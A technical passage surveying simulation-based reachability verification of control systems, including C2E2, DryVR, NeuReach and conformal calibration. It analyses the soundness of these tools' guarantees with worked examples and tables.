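Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan object in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions* (2013) that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance. For the system $\dot x = -x^3$, it can be too large or too small. The trajectories are $\xi(x_0,t) = x_0/\sqrt{1+2x_0^2t}$, and their sensitivity is $(1+2x_0^2t)^{-3/2}$. At $x_0 = 0$ the sensitivity is always 1, so for a ball of radius 1 the estimate at $t=1$ is 1, while the true expansion is only 0.577. At $x_0 = 1$ the sensitivity at $t=1$ is 0.192, so the estimate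 for a ball of radius 1 is also 0.192. That ball contains the starting point 0, whose trajectory is 0.577 away from the centre's at $t=1$, so the estimate is too small by a factor of three.

Only an underestimate can produce a false proof. Suppose that the initial set is the interval from 0 to 2 and that states below 0.1 are unsafe at $t = 1$. The simulation from the centre ends at 0.577. The estimated tube runs from 0.385 to 0.770, well outside the unsafe set, but the trajectory from 0 stays at 0 and is unsafe.

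The estimate can still guide a search. Dang, Donzé and colleagues extended it to systems with disturbances in *Sensitive State-Space Exploration* (2008) by adding a second matrix, the derivative of the state with respect to the input. Their algorithm grows a tree of simulated trajectories and widens only those that come close to the unsafe set. On a simplified quadrotor with a sensor error, a widened trajectory exceeded the permitted tilt of 0.15 radians, and the algorithm declared the system not robustly safe. If no trajectory, widened or not, reaches the unsafe set, the algorithm reports only that it found no violation.

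### Discrepancy functions

Duggirala and colleagues replace the estimate with a discrepancy function, which the designer supplies along with the model. They compare this function to a loop invariant, a statement a programmer adds so that a verifier can prove the program correct.

Their definition allows the designer to measure the separation of two states by a function $V(x_1,x_2)$ other than ordinary distance. $V$ must be zero only when the states coincide, and it must lie between two increasing functions of the distance, so that a bound on one gives a bound on the other. The designer also supplies a function $\beta$ with

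$$V(\xi(x_1,t),\,\xi(x_2,t)) \;\le\; \beta(x_1,x_2,t),$$

where $\beta$ tends to zero as $x_1$ and $x_2$ approach each other. The trajectories themselves need not converge over time. This freedom in choosing $V$ is useful because two trajectories can move apart for a while in ordinary distance even though a suitably skewed measure of their separation shrinks throughout.

The Lipschitz bound is a discrepancy function, but it can only grow. A contraction metric can prove convergence. It is a symmetric, positive definite matrix $M$, possibly varying with state and time, such that for some $c > 0$

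$$J^{\mathsf T}M + MJ + \dot M + cM \;\preceq\; 0,$$

meaning that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. For a constant $M$ the argument is short. If $y$ is the difference between two trajectories, the condition makes $y^{\mathsf T}My$ decay at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. An incremental Lyapunov function is more general. It is a measure of separation that decreases along every pair of distinct trajectories, though not necessarily at an exponential rate.

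Duggirala and colleagues compared the three on a model of a circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. Proving the same avoid claim took 70 simulations with the Lipschitz constant and 10 with either the contraction metric or the incremental Lyapunov function.

For linear systems, a computer can often find a quadratic discrepancy function. For nonlinear systems, Duggirala and colleagues propose a search by convex optimisation, which may fail. They took most of the discrepancy functions for their benchmarks from published papers and derived the rest by hand.

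### The C2E2 algorithm

C2E2, short for Check Execute Compare Engine, keeps the loop of covering, simulating and refining, but it widens trajectories by a discrepancy function, and its simulator returns regions instead of points.

Ordinary simulation could invalidate the proof in two ways. A numerical solver makes small errors, so the true state may be unsafe when the computed one is not. A trajectory can also pass through the unsafe set between two sampled times. For example, a mass that moves at speed 1 and is sampled every 0.1 seconds can cross an unsafe strip 0.05 wide without being sampled inside it. Duggirala and colleagues therefore use VNODE-LP, which returns, for each time step, a region that contains the true trajectory throughout that step. If a region is wider than a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, the simulator shortens the step.

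C2E2 widens these regions to form the tube. If the tube misses the unsafe set, C2E2 removes the ball from the list of starts still to check. It returns "UNSAFE" only if an entire region lies inside the unsafe set, since the true state could be anywhere in that region. Otherwise, it splits the ball, tightens the simulation error and tries again.

The soundness theorem holds because C2E2 returns "SAFE" only when the removed balls cover the initial set, and the tube of each removed ball contains all trajectories from that ball. C2E2 is also relatively complete, meaning that it reaches an answer for any system that is either unsafe or safe by some positive margin. If the system is safe by such a margin, the tubes eventually fit within the margin as the balls and the simulation error shrink. For an unsafe system, Duggirala and colleagues assume that the unsafe set is open, meaning that it does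 not include its boundary. Any initial state close enough to an unsafe one then also leads into the unsafe set, so a fine enough cover has a ball whose centre does too.

If the system is safe with no margin, the algorithm may run forever. It also assumes arbitrarily precise arithmetic, so the 2013 implementation stops without an answer when the balls reach a size of $10^{-7}$.

### Local bounds from the Jacobian

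The need for a hand-made discrepancy function limited the tool's use. In 2015 Fan and Mitra removed it by computing a bound along each simulation. Their method rests on the matrix measure, which *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) defines as

$$\mu(A) = \lim_{h\to 0^+}\frac{\|I + hA\| - 1}{h} = \tfrac12\lambda_{\max}(A + A^{\mathsf T}),$$

where the second expression holds for ordinary Euclidean distance and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The matrix measure is the fastest rate at which $\dot y = Ay$ can lengthen a vector $y$, relative to its length. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, it can be negative, and it then proves that trajectories converge.

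To apply it to a nonlinear system, let $y$ be the difference between two trajectories. By the mean value theorem, $\dot y = \bar J y$, where $\bar J$ is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line between the two states. Differentiating the squared length gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y\|^2 = y^{\mathsf T}(\bar J + \bar J^{\mathsf T})\,y \;\le\; 2b\,\|y\|^2,$$

if $b$ is at least as large as $\mu(J)$ at every state on the line. The distance therefore grows by a factor of at most $e^{bt}$. It remains to find $b$, and for this one needs to know where the trajectories are, which is what the method is trying to establish.

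Fan and Mitra avoid the circular reasoning by applying the Lipschitz constant over one short step at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the tube's current radius, $\varepsilon$ the largest diameter of a simulated region, and $\tau$ the length of the next step.

1. Take the convex hull of the two simulated regions at the ends of the step and widen it by $(\Delta+\varepsilon)e^{L\tau}$. The resulting set contains all trajectories in the tube during the step.
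2. Compute $\mu(J)$ at the centre of this set.
3. Bound how far $J + J^{\mathsf T}$ can differ from its value at the centre, anywhere in the set, and add half the norm of that difference to $\mu(J)$. The sum is $b$, because adding a symmetric matrix $E$ to another changes its eigenvalues by at most $\|E\|$.
4. Replace $\Delta$ by $(\Delta+\varepsilon)e^{b\tau}$ and go on to the next step.

The Lipschitz constant hardly affects the result. In the running example $L = 3.70$, so with time steps of 0.01 seconds it widens the set in step 1 by less than 4 per cent, and the radius then changes at the better rate $b$. The simulation error matters more, because step 4 adds $\varepsilon$ at every time step. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the radius grows by 0.001 over 1,000 time steps even when $b = 0$ and the trajectories do not diverge.

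The matrix measure can be positive even when a system's trajectories do not diverge. For Fan and Mitra's example, an oscillator, the matrix measure gives a bound of $e^t$, although the true distances stay bounded. A linear change of coordinates, chosen from the Jacobian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors, replaces $e^t$ with the constant $\sqrt 3$, which comes from converting distances to the new coordinates and back.

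In the running example, $J$ is constant while the controller is unsaturated, and $\mu(J) = (\sqrt{10}-3)/2 \approx 0.081$. In coordinates aligned with the eigenvectors, the rate is $-1$, but converting the bound back to the original coordinates multiplies it by about 6.2. The table gives each method's upper bound on the factor by which a distance can change.

| Method | $t = 1$ | $t = 2$ | $t = 5$ |
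|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.021 |
| Matrix measure | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| Matrix measure, eigenvector coordinates | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.042 |
| Lipschitz constant | about 40 | about 1,600 | about 110 million |

At $t=1$ the plain matrix measure gives the best of the three bounds. It still doesn't capture the contraction, because it is computed as if the displacement always pointed in the worst direction, whereas the loop turns the displacement away from that direction. The change of coordinates starts to give a better bound at about $t = 1.7$. C2E2 has a setting for this trade-off.

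Fan and Mitra found that the change of coordinates cut the number of simulations from 1,159 to 81 for a robot arm and from 1,353 to 41 for two coupled Van der Pol oscillators. However, their experiments did not meet all of their theorem's premises. They took the absolute error setting of Matlab's ordinary solver as the simulation error, but that setting controls only the solver's estimate of its error and does not guarantee a bound on the true error.

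The same caution applies to the released tool. *Automatic reachability analysis for nonlinear hybrid models with C2E2* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that derives the Jacobian from the equations and offers two simulators: CAPD, which returns guaranteed regions, and a standard solver from the Boost library. Only CAPD supports a proof. Fan and colleagues contrast C2E2 with Donzé's tool Breach, which estimates the Jacobian numerically and so handles more complex models, but without rigorous guarantees. The University of Illinois released C2E2 as open-source software with version 2.1 in 2020.

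### The powertrain benchmark

Toyota engineers published a set of engine-control models as a challenge to verification researchers. Falsification tools had found violations in the models. In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge* (2015), Duggirala, Fan and colleagues verified one of the models using C2E2 with the local bounds. To their knowledge, nobody had previously proved a requirement for any model in the set.

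The controller has to keep the air-fuel ratio, which affects emissions and fuel efficiency, near a target value. The model's main variables are the intake pressure, an estimate of that pressure, the air-fuel ratio and an internal variable of the controller. They follow highly nonlinear polynomial equations that differ between four modes: startup, normal, power and sensor failure. C2E2 analyzes such a system one mode at a time and uses the states reachable at the end of one mode as the initial set of the next.

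| Requirement on the air-fuel ratio | Result | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20% of target, all modes | proved | 53 | 11 min 58 s |
| Within 5% of target, normal mode | proved | 50 | 10 min 28 s |
| Within 2% of target from 1 s after a throttle rise, normal mode | proved | 50 | 10 min 15 s |
| Within 2% of target, startup mode | violated | 2 | 24 s |
| Within 10% of target, power mode | violated | 4 | 43 s |
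| Within 5% of target from 0.5 s after entering power mode | violated | 4 | 45 s |

C2E2 stops at the first violation, so checking the violated requirements took far less time. When the engineers allowed the engine one second instead of half a second to settle in power mode, C2E2 proved the last requirement.

The proofs hold for every initial state within the assumed measurement error, but they cover only two families of driver behaviour from the benchmark. C2E2 could not handle requirements that involve an integral over time, or the benchmark's more realistic models, which contain delays and look-up tables. The controller is also conventional.

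### How the cover grows with dimension

The algorithm needs more balls when the reachable states come closer to the unsafe set. On the four-dimensional robot arm, Fan and Mitra needed five simulations when angles above 3 were unsafe, 17 for angles above 2.18 and 161 for angles above 2.15. With the threshold at 2.14, the arm was unsafe, and the algorithm found a violation after 45 simulations. The number of balls also grows with the size of the initial set. For a model of a fixed-wing aircraft with seven state variables, one simulation covered an initial set of diameter 20, while a diameter of 40 took 257 and a diameter of 50 took 24,001.

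Such increases get steeper with the number $n$ of uncertain initial values. If a proof needs $m$ balls along each axis, a uniform grid needs $m^n$ balls in total. The diagonal of a cube with fixed side length also grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so either the balls that cover the cubes must be larger or the cubes must be smaller.

The table gives the number of simulations in a uniform grid for systems made of one, two or three copies of the running example, using three of the growth factors above. Each copy has its own mass and controller. Every mass starts in the square of states used earlier, and the system is unsafe if any mass has a position of 0.25 or more at $t = 1$.

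| State variables | True factor (0.80) | Matrix measure (1.08) | Lipschitz constant (about 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 14,884 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 900 million |
| 6 | 729 | 4,096 | 90 trillion |

These masses do not interact, so an engineer would check them one at a time, which a coupled system does not allow. A better bound then makes a proof feasible in a few more dimensions, but the number of simulations still rises exponentially. Even with the true factor, the ball is larger than necessary because it is widened equally in all directions, while the loop contracts some directions much more than others.

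Local refinement helps if only a small part of the initial set leads near the unsafe set. Its benefit varied in the 2013 experiments by Duggirala and colleagues. For a group of vehicles with four variables each, the number of simulations doubled with every vehicle added, from 32 for three vehicles to 256 for six. For a chain of connected tanks, it rose only from 76 to 124 as the number of variables went from 18 to 30.

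The largest system in Fan and Mitra's tests is a linear helicopter model with 28 state variables, for which they report 585 simulations. Halving a cube along all 28 axes would produce 268 million smaller cubes, so their refinement must have split only a few axes, as in Donzé and Maler's 50-dimensional example. The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof by covering will be.

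### What a neural-network controller does to the bound

Fan and Mitra did not test their method on any system with a neural-network controller. The method extends to such systems in principle, since the network only adds the term $\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$ to the Jacobian, but this term can change a lot over a short distance.

Replace the clipped force of the running example by the smooth function $u = -\tanh(2x_1+3x_2)$. The Jacobian becomes

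$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -2s & -3s\end{pmatrix},$$

where $s$ is the slope of the tanh, which is 1 at the origin and falls towards 0 where the controller saturates. For every $s$ in this range the matrix measure is at most 0.5, so no distance can grow by more than a factor of 1.65 in one second. Fan and Mitra's method may give a much worse bound. If the set in step 1 is centred on the origin and extends far into saturation, the measure at the centre is 0.08, but the variation adds up to 3.30. The resulting rate of 3.38 allows distances to grow thirtyfold, almost as much as the Lipschitz constant does. The method adds the worst growth at the centre to the worst effect of the variation, although the two occur in different directions.

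Smaller balls reduce this loss. Keeping the rate below about 0.4 near the origin requires the slope to vary by no more than 10 per cent, which limits the set's radius to about 0.09. A network with many units can change its slope in many places, so it may need small balls almost everywhere. One can also bound $\mu(J)$ over the whole range of slopes directly, as interval methods do.

The tool's guarantee doesn't cover ReLU controllers, because Fan and colleagues restrict the tool to equations with continuously differentiable right-hand sides. This limit comes from the implementation more than from the underlying argument. Along the straight line between two states, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so one can average the Jacobians of the pieces instead of integrating a continuous one. The clipped example has only two different Jacobians, with measures of 0.08 and 0.5, so distances grow by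 a factor of at most 1.65 in one second, close to the true maximum of 1.62. A network with $N$ ReLUs can have up to $2^N$ patterns of active units, and a proof needs a bound for every pattern that occurs inside the tube.

Fan and Mitra also give a discrepancy bound for systems with inputs, which would require only a Lipschitz constant of the network. The bound treats the difference between two controllers' outputs as a disturbance that pushes the trajectories apart. For the running example, with outputs held constant over very short intervals, it allows distances to grow by a factor of about 100 per second. This is worse than the plain Lipschitz bound because it assumes that every reaction of the controller pushes the trajectories apart, including the braking force that stabilizes the loop.

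The network verifier adds a further error. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) proves a bound on the width of boxes that enclose the reachable states of a neural-network controlled loop. The bound grows exponentially with time and depends on the loop's fastest rate of expansion within the box, the box's initial width and the verifier's error. Splitting a box reduces its initial width and may reduce the other two. The paper's algorithm tracks how fast each box expands and splits only those about to exceed a chosen width. It can reuse the verifier's result for the original box on its parts, so many of the splits take little computation. On one benchmark, it produced estimates 33 per cent more accurate than those of existing partitioning methods in a quarter of the time.

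C2E2 and these box methods both require the plant's equations. A designer who has only a simulator has to learn the bound on the distance between trajectories from simulations, which tools such as DryVR do by random sampling.

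## DryVR and NeuReach: bounds learned from random simulations

Car makers often cannot supply the equations that C2E2 needs, because their models mix simulation code, look-up tables and hand-made blocks. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) therefore learns the bound from random simulations. In one example, automatic emergency braking, the logic that decides when to brake is fairly clean code, but the vehicle's dynamics have hundreds of parameters and are available only as a simulator. DryVR represents the logic as a transition graph, which lists the system's modes and the time intervals in which it may switch between them. It treats the simulator for each mode as a black box.

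### Fitting an exponential bound

For each mode, DryVR looks for constants $K$ and $\gamma$ such that any two trajectories satisfy

$$\|\xi(y,t)-\xi(x,t)\| \;\le\; K e^{\gamma t}\,\|y-x\| .$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\|\xi(y,t)-\xi(x,t)\|}{\|y-x\|} \;\le\; \gamma t + \ln K .$$

Each pair of simulated trajectories gives one point per sampled time, with time on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the growth factor on the vertical axis. The bound fits the data if no point lies above the line $\gamma t + \ln K$. A linear program can find such a line, and Fan and colleagues choose one that minimises $\gamma T + \ln K$, its height at the final time $T$.

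Taken literally, this objective doesn't determine a unique line. The objective stays the same if a line is pivoted about the highest point at time $T$ until it is steep enough to clear every earlier point. An implementation therefore also has to keep $K$ small.

In the unsaturated running example, a good fit over five seconds is about $3.16\,e^{-t}$. It bounds the distance between two trajectories by 1.16 times its initial value at $t=1$, 0.43 times at $t=2$ and 0.021 times at $t=5$. The matrix measure in eigenvector coordinates proves factors about twice as large. The learned bound can be tighter because it only has to cover the trajectories in the sample.

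DryVR can also fit a separate rate $\gamma_i$ to each of several time intervals. It makes each interval as long as possible while keeping the rate below 2, since higher rates gave very wide tubes. The published formula for this version includes the factor $K$ only once, but each interval can contribute its own factor of $K$, so the formula is correct only if $K=1$.

### How many samples the claim needs

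Fan and colleagues state that if the fit uses

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

independent points, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the line fails on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all points, weighted by the sampling distribution. For 1 per cent error at 99.9 per cent confidence, $k = 100 \times \ln 1000 \approx 690.8$, so 691 points suffice. Statisticians call such a claim probably approximately correct. "Probably" refers to the confidence, and "approximately" to the permitted error.

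The proof uses the same argument as the earlier one for 459 safe runs. If the failures have total probability greater than $\varepsilon$, then $k$ random points all miss them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k \le e^{-\varepsilon k} \le \delta$. But this argument holds only for a line chosen before the data. DryVR chooses its line to clear the sampled points, so they agree with it by construction.

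A correct count has to allow for the two fitted parameters. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, quote a theorem for convex fitting problems that does so. With two parameters and no discarded points, it requires

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k + k\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{k-1} \;\le\; \delta ,$$

which gives 920 points instead of 691. With 691, the confidence falls from 99.9 to 99.2 per cent. Alternatively, the engineer can fit the line first and then test it on 691 fresh points. If none lies above the line, the original claim holds.

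The points must also be independent, so each needs its own pair of trajectories, and 691 points require 1,382 simulations. Fan and colleagues ran 10 to 20. Twenty trajectories form 190 pairs with at least 100 time points each, but at most ten pairs can be chosen without reusing a trajectory. Ten independent points are enough to conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that the line fails on less than about 62 per cent of points.

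The better evidence for DryVR's bounds comes from a separate test, in which Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 further trajectories for dozens of modes and checked the bound on every pair of them at every time point. Bounds fitted to more than 10 trajectories held at 96 per cent of the test points, and those fitted to more than 20 held at over 99.9 per cent.

Even a correctly established error of 1 per cent is a fraction of all combinations of a pair of starts and a time, so every pair could violate the bound during the last hundredth of the time interval. The failures could also be concentrated in the pairs that matter most for verification. A proof that covers the initial set with small balls compares each centre with its close neighbours. If starts are uniform on an interval of length 1, only about 1 per cent of random pairs lie within 0.005 of each other, so the bound could fail for all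 of these close pairs.

### From the learned bound to a verdict

DryVR first runs random executions and stops if one is unsafe, a result that does not depend on the learned bounds. Otherwise, like C2E2, it analyses one mode at a time, widens simulated trajectories into tubes and refines them until it can decide whether the system is safe. It learns a new bound in each mode, and the part of a tube that falls within the permitted switching times becomes the initial set of the next mode. It can refine by splitting the switching intervals as well as the initial set.

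Fan and colleagues tested DryVR on driving scenarios in which two cars must not come too close, and on two engine and transmission controllers. None of the systems had a neural-network controller.

| System | Vertices in the graph | Result | Refinements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powertrain control | 5 | safe | 2 | 217 s |
| Overtaking, other car starts at 14 to 16 | 12 | safe | 4 | 208 s |
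| Overtaking, other car starts at 4 to 6.5 | 12 | unsafe | 5 | 153 s |
| Merging behind a car, first initial set | 7 | safe | 0 | 55 s |
| Merging behind a car, second initial set | 7 | unsafe | none reported | 39 s |
| Overtaking with a third car well ahead | 6 | safe | 4 | 198 s |
| Overtaking with a third car close ahead | 6 | unsafe | none reported | 21 s |
| Automatic transmission | 4 | safe | 2 | 109 s |

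The powertrain also shows how a guarantee for a limited time can extend to unlimited time. If every state at the end of a cycle of modes lies in the set of states where the cycle started, the system can repeat the cycle forever without reaching new states. DryVR computed an air-fuel ratio between 14.68 and 14.71 at the start of a cycle and between 14.69 and 14.70 at its end, and the other variables also ended within their starting ranges.

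The soundness theorem assumes that every learned bound holds for all pairs of trajectories at all times, but the sampling result establishes only a small error. Fan and colleagues combine the two and call the result a probabilistic soundness guarantee. However, 99.9 per cent confidence that a bound's error is at most 1 per cent does not give the same confidence that the bound has no error. The confidence also weakens with each bound a proof uses. If DryVR learns one bound for each of the 12 vertices of the overtaking graph, each at 99.9 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one exceeds its permitted error may be as high as 1.2 per cent.

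### A case where the bound holds for 99 per cent of pairs

Consider a plant with $\dot x_1 = 0$ and $\dot x_2 = u$, and a controller made of three ReLU units:

$$u = 500\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.298) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.302)\bigr].$$

The output is a narrow spike that rises to 1 at $x_1 = 0.3$ and is zero unless $x_1$ lies between 0.298 and 0.302. Every trajectory starts with $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. States with $x_2 \ge 0.6$ are unsafe, and the time limit is one second.

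Two trajectories that both start outside the spike stay the same distance apart. In $0.996^2$, or 99.2 per cent, of random pairs, both start outside it, so the bound with $K=1$ and $\gamma=0$ meets the 1 per cent error limit. A ball of radius 0.5 around $(0.5, 0)$ covers the initial set. The trajectory from its centre doesn't move, so the tube around it reaches no higher than $x_2 = 0.5$. The verdict after one simulation is "SAFE", even though the trajectory from $(0.3, 0)$ reaches $x_2 = 1$.

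There is a 92 per cent probability that twenty random trajectories all miss the spike, in which case the fit returns this bound. With 1,382 trajectories the probability falls to 0.4 per cent, but it is 58 per cent if the spike is a tenth as wide.

A sample that lands on the spike may not help either. Suppose one sampled pair starts at $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_1 = 0.8$, and its distance grows from 0.5 to 1.118, a factor of 2.24. If the fit raises the bound to that factor, the first tube touches the unsafe set and DryVR refines to two balls of radius 0.25. With the same bound, both new tubes stay below 0.56 and the verdict is again "SAFE". The true growth factor for close pairs on the side of the spike is about 500, but distant pairs do not show it.

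The example also shows that a set can contain most of the end states while others lie far outside it. The segment $x_2 = 0$ contains 99.6 per cent of the end states, but one end state is a full unit away. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studies which conditions on the geometry, the dynamics and the probability density make it possible to bound this distance from the probability that the set covers.

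### NeuReach

DryVR learns a new bound for every initial set and widens trajectories equally in all directions. Sun and Mitra (2022), in *NeuReach*, train one network for a whole family of initial sets. Given an initial set $X_0$, such as a ball described by its centre and radius, and a time $t$, the network outputs a matrix $C$. The predicted reachable set is the ellipsoid

$$\{\,x : \|C\,(x - c(t))\| \le 1\,\},$$

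where $c(t)$ is the simulated trajectory from the centre of $X_0$.

A training sample consists of an initial set, a time and a start $x_0$ in the set. Let $g = \|C(\xi(x_0,t)-c(t))\|$, so that the state lies outside the ellipsoid when $g > 1$. The training loss is the average over all samples of

$$\max\Bigl\{0,\; \frac{g-1}{\alpha}+1\Bigr\} \;-\; \lambda \ln\det(C^{\mathsf T}C).$$

The first term penalises states outside the ellipsoid, or just inside its edge, and the second penalises large ellipsoids. Sun and Mitra set $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.03$ by default. A larger $\lambda$ gives smaller sets but more errors.

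This compromise should limit the fraction of errors in the training data. Multiplying $C$ by $1+s$, for a small $s$, raises the first term by about $s/\alpha$ for each sample near or outside the edge, and lowers the second by $2n\lambda s$, where $n$ is the dimension of the ellipsoid. These effects balance at a minimum, so at most a fraction of about $2n\lambda\alpha$ of the samples can lie outside, or 0.018 per cent in three dimensions.

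Sun and Mitra tested the trained networks on ten new initial sets per system, with 100 trajectories from each. The table gives the fraction of sampled states outside the predicted set and the total volume of the sets over all time steps.

| System | NeuReach: error | NeuReach: volume | DryVR: error | DryVR: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 0.1% | 17.9 | 0.3% | 38.3 |
| Van der Pol | 0.1% | 39.2 | 0.2% | 76.4 |
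| Quadrotor with neural controller | 1.9% | 374 | 2.1% | 1,025,146 |
| F-16, spherical initial sets | 0.4% | 28,154 | 0.4% | 62,652 |
| F-16, box-shaped initial sets | 2.5% | 31,466 | not supported | not supported |

The quadrotor, the benchmark with a neural-network controller, has eight state variables, but NeuReach predicts only the three for position. Its error of 1.9 per cent is about 100 times what should remain on the training data after minimising the loss, so either training stopped short of a minimum or the network generalises poorly from its 100 training sets to new ones. NeuReach's volume is less than a two-thousandth of DryVR's. The comparison may overstate DryVR's usual volume, because Sun and Mitra fitted a single DryVR bound to the training data for all initial sets, whereas DryVR normally fits a separate bound to each initial set.

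After several minutes of training, NeuReach takes about 0.3 milliseconds to make a prediction for the quadrotor, fast enough to monitor a system in operation. For the F-16, whose controller is meant to prevent collisions with the ground, Sun and Mitra plot a tube that stays above zero altitude and call this a successful verification. But the average error is 2.5 per cent, so the tube doesn't prove that every trajectory stays above the ground.

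NeuReach's theorem concerns the probability that a random state lies outside its predicted set, when the user's chosen distributions supply the initial set, the time and the start. For $N$ independent training samples and any $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$ this error is at most

$$\text{(average first term of the loss, with each sample capped at 1)} \;+\; \frac{12}{\alpha}\,L_g\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}} \;+\; \varepsilon,$$

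where $p$ is the number of network parameters and $L_g$ limits how fast $g$ changes with them. With the default settings, $N$ is 100,000 and $p$ is roughly 5,000, so the middle term is about $2{,}700\,L_g$. An error probability cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem gives no information unless $L_g$ is below about 0.0004. If $L_g$ were 1, bringing the middle term down to 0.01 would take about seven quadrillion samples. The default samples are not independent either, because they reuse 1,000 trajectories at 100 times each.

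Sun and Mitra draw the starting points from the boundary of each initial set. For a differential equation, a tube that contains all trajectories from the boundary also contains those from the interior. But if 1 per cent of the boundary leads outside the predicted set, the share of the interior that does so may be much larger. The stated error is also an average over initial sets, so 1.9 per cent could mean that the prediction fails completely for about one set in 50.

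### Conformal calibration

Split conformal prediction can provide a usable guarantee where NeuReach's theorem does not. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the method, which keeps the trained predictor fixed and corrects its output using $K$ held-out calibration simulations. Each calibration simulation receives a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the true state. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the correction $q$ is the score with rank $\lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counted from the smallest. The corrected prediction includes everything within $q$ of the original one. It contains the outcome of a new simulation with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the new simulation and the calibration simulations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order.

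This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and the engineer has only one. Dietrich and colleagues give the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With 99 simulations and $\alpha = 0.01$, $q$ is the largest score, and coverage has a 37 per cent chance of being below 99 per cent. For 99.9 per cent confidence in at least 99 per cent coverage, the engineer needs the largest of 688 scores. DryVR's sample size is almost exactly the same because both come from the inequality $0.99^k \le 0.001$.

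The engineer must also choose the error rate before seeing the scores. Dietrich and colleagues show that if the engineer instead sets the rate from the number of observed violations, the conformal guarantee is weaker than a plain test on fresh data. If 691 test simulations show no violation, the plain test certifies an error rate below 1.0 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence, while the conformal guarantee certifies only a rate below 1.9 per cent.

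Recent work applies calibration to learned reachable sets. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2026) widens a predicted set by the conformal correction along every coordinate axis, and notes that this coverage is weaker than guaranteed containment. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) estimates a model from trajectories, calibrates its error and gives a guarantee for the particular calibration set used.

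### Calibrating a sensitivity approximator

The same procedure could calibrate NeuralExplorer's forward network $N_\Phi$, which predicts a trajectory from a nearby anchor. The engineer fixes the network and the anchors, draws 688 starts $x_i$ from a distribution over the initial set and simulates each one. With $a_i$ as the anchor nearest to $x_i$, the score is the largest prediction error over the sampled times:

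$$s_i = \max_t \bigl\|\,\xi(x_i,t) - \xi(a_i,t) - N_\Phi(a_i,\,x_i-a_i,\,t)\,\bigr\| .$$

Let $q$ be the largest score. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the true trajectory stays within $q$ of the predicted one at every sampled time for at least 99 per cent of starts. Each start has a single score, which rules out a case that DryVR's points allow, where every start fails at certain times. If a neural-network verifier then proves that every predicted trajectory stays more than $q$ from the unsafe set, at least 99 per cent of starts are safe at the sampled times.

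If all 688 simulations avoided the unsafe set, they would support the same conclusion without a network. The calibrated network is more useful when the designer checks many unsafe sets, including ones chosen after seeing the data, because $q$ is valid for all of them at once.

Calibration would still leave up to 1 per cent of starts uncovered, and the engineer would not know which ones. In the example with the spike, a network that always predicts no motion in $x_2$ has zero error on 99.6 per cent of starts. There is a 6 per cent chance that all 688 simulations miss the spike, in which case $q$ is zero.

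The inverse network that guides NExG is harder to calibrate. Goyal and colleagues train it on simulated trajectories alone, so held-out pairs are easy to produce. But the NExG theorem requires an error limit at every state. The search also chooses each query based on the results of earlier ones, so the queries are not exchangeable with the held-out pairs.

### When conditions shift

A calibrated guarantee holds for the distribution from which the calibration starts were drawn. In the spike example, 0.16 per cent of starts are unsafe when $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1. If the system later starts only between 0.29 and 0.31, the share rises to 8 per cent, although the loop has not changed.

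Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known shift by weighting each calibration run according to how much more likely its start is in operation than in calibration. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* uses such weights to approximate the correction, and *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* notes that these likelihood ratios must be known. They are known here, but only about 14 of 688 calibration starts would lie in the new range, too few to support a claim about 99 per cent of starts.

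Weighting the calibration samples cannot correct for initial states outside the range they were drawn from. Suppose a linear predictor for the running example is calibrated on masses released at rest from positions between 0.2 and 1.2. Its error at $t=1$ is at most 0.074 on this range, but 0.92 for a mass released at 3.2, where the controller stays saturated.

Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit on how far the distribution of trajectories can shift between calibration and test. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) assumes such a limit and enlarges the correction accordingly. If the shift can change the probability of any event by at most $\varepsilon$, the engineer keeps 90 per cent coverage by calibrating for 90 per cent plus $\varepsilon$, which becomes impossible once $\varepsilon$ reaches 10 per cent.

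*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) measured the shift between calibration and test data in its case studies and found it much larger in every case than robust conformal prediction allows. Even test data meant to come from the calibration conditions exceeded this limit. Neither ordinary nor robust conformal prediction kept its guarantee, and coverage fell below the 90 per cent target in nearly all cases.

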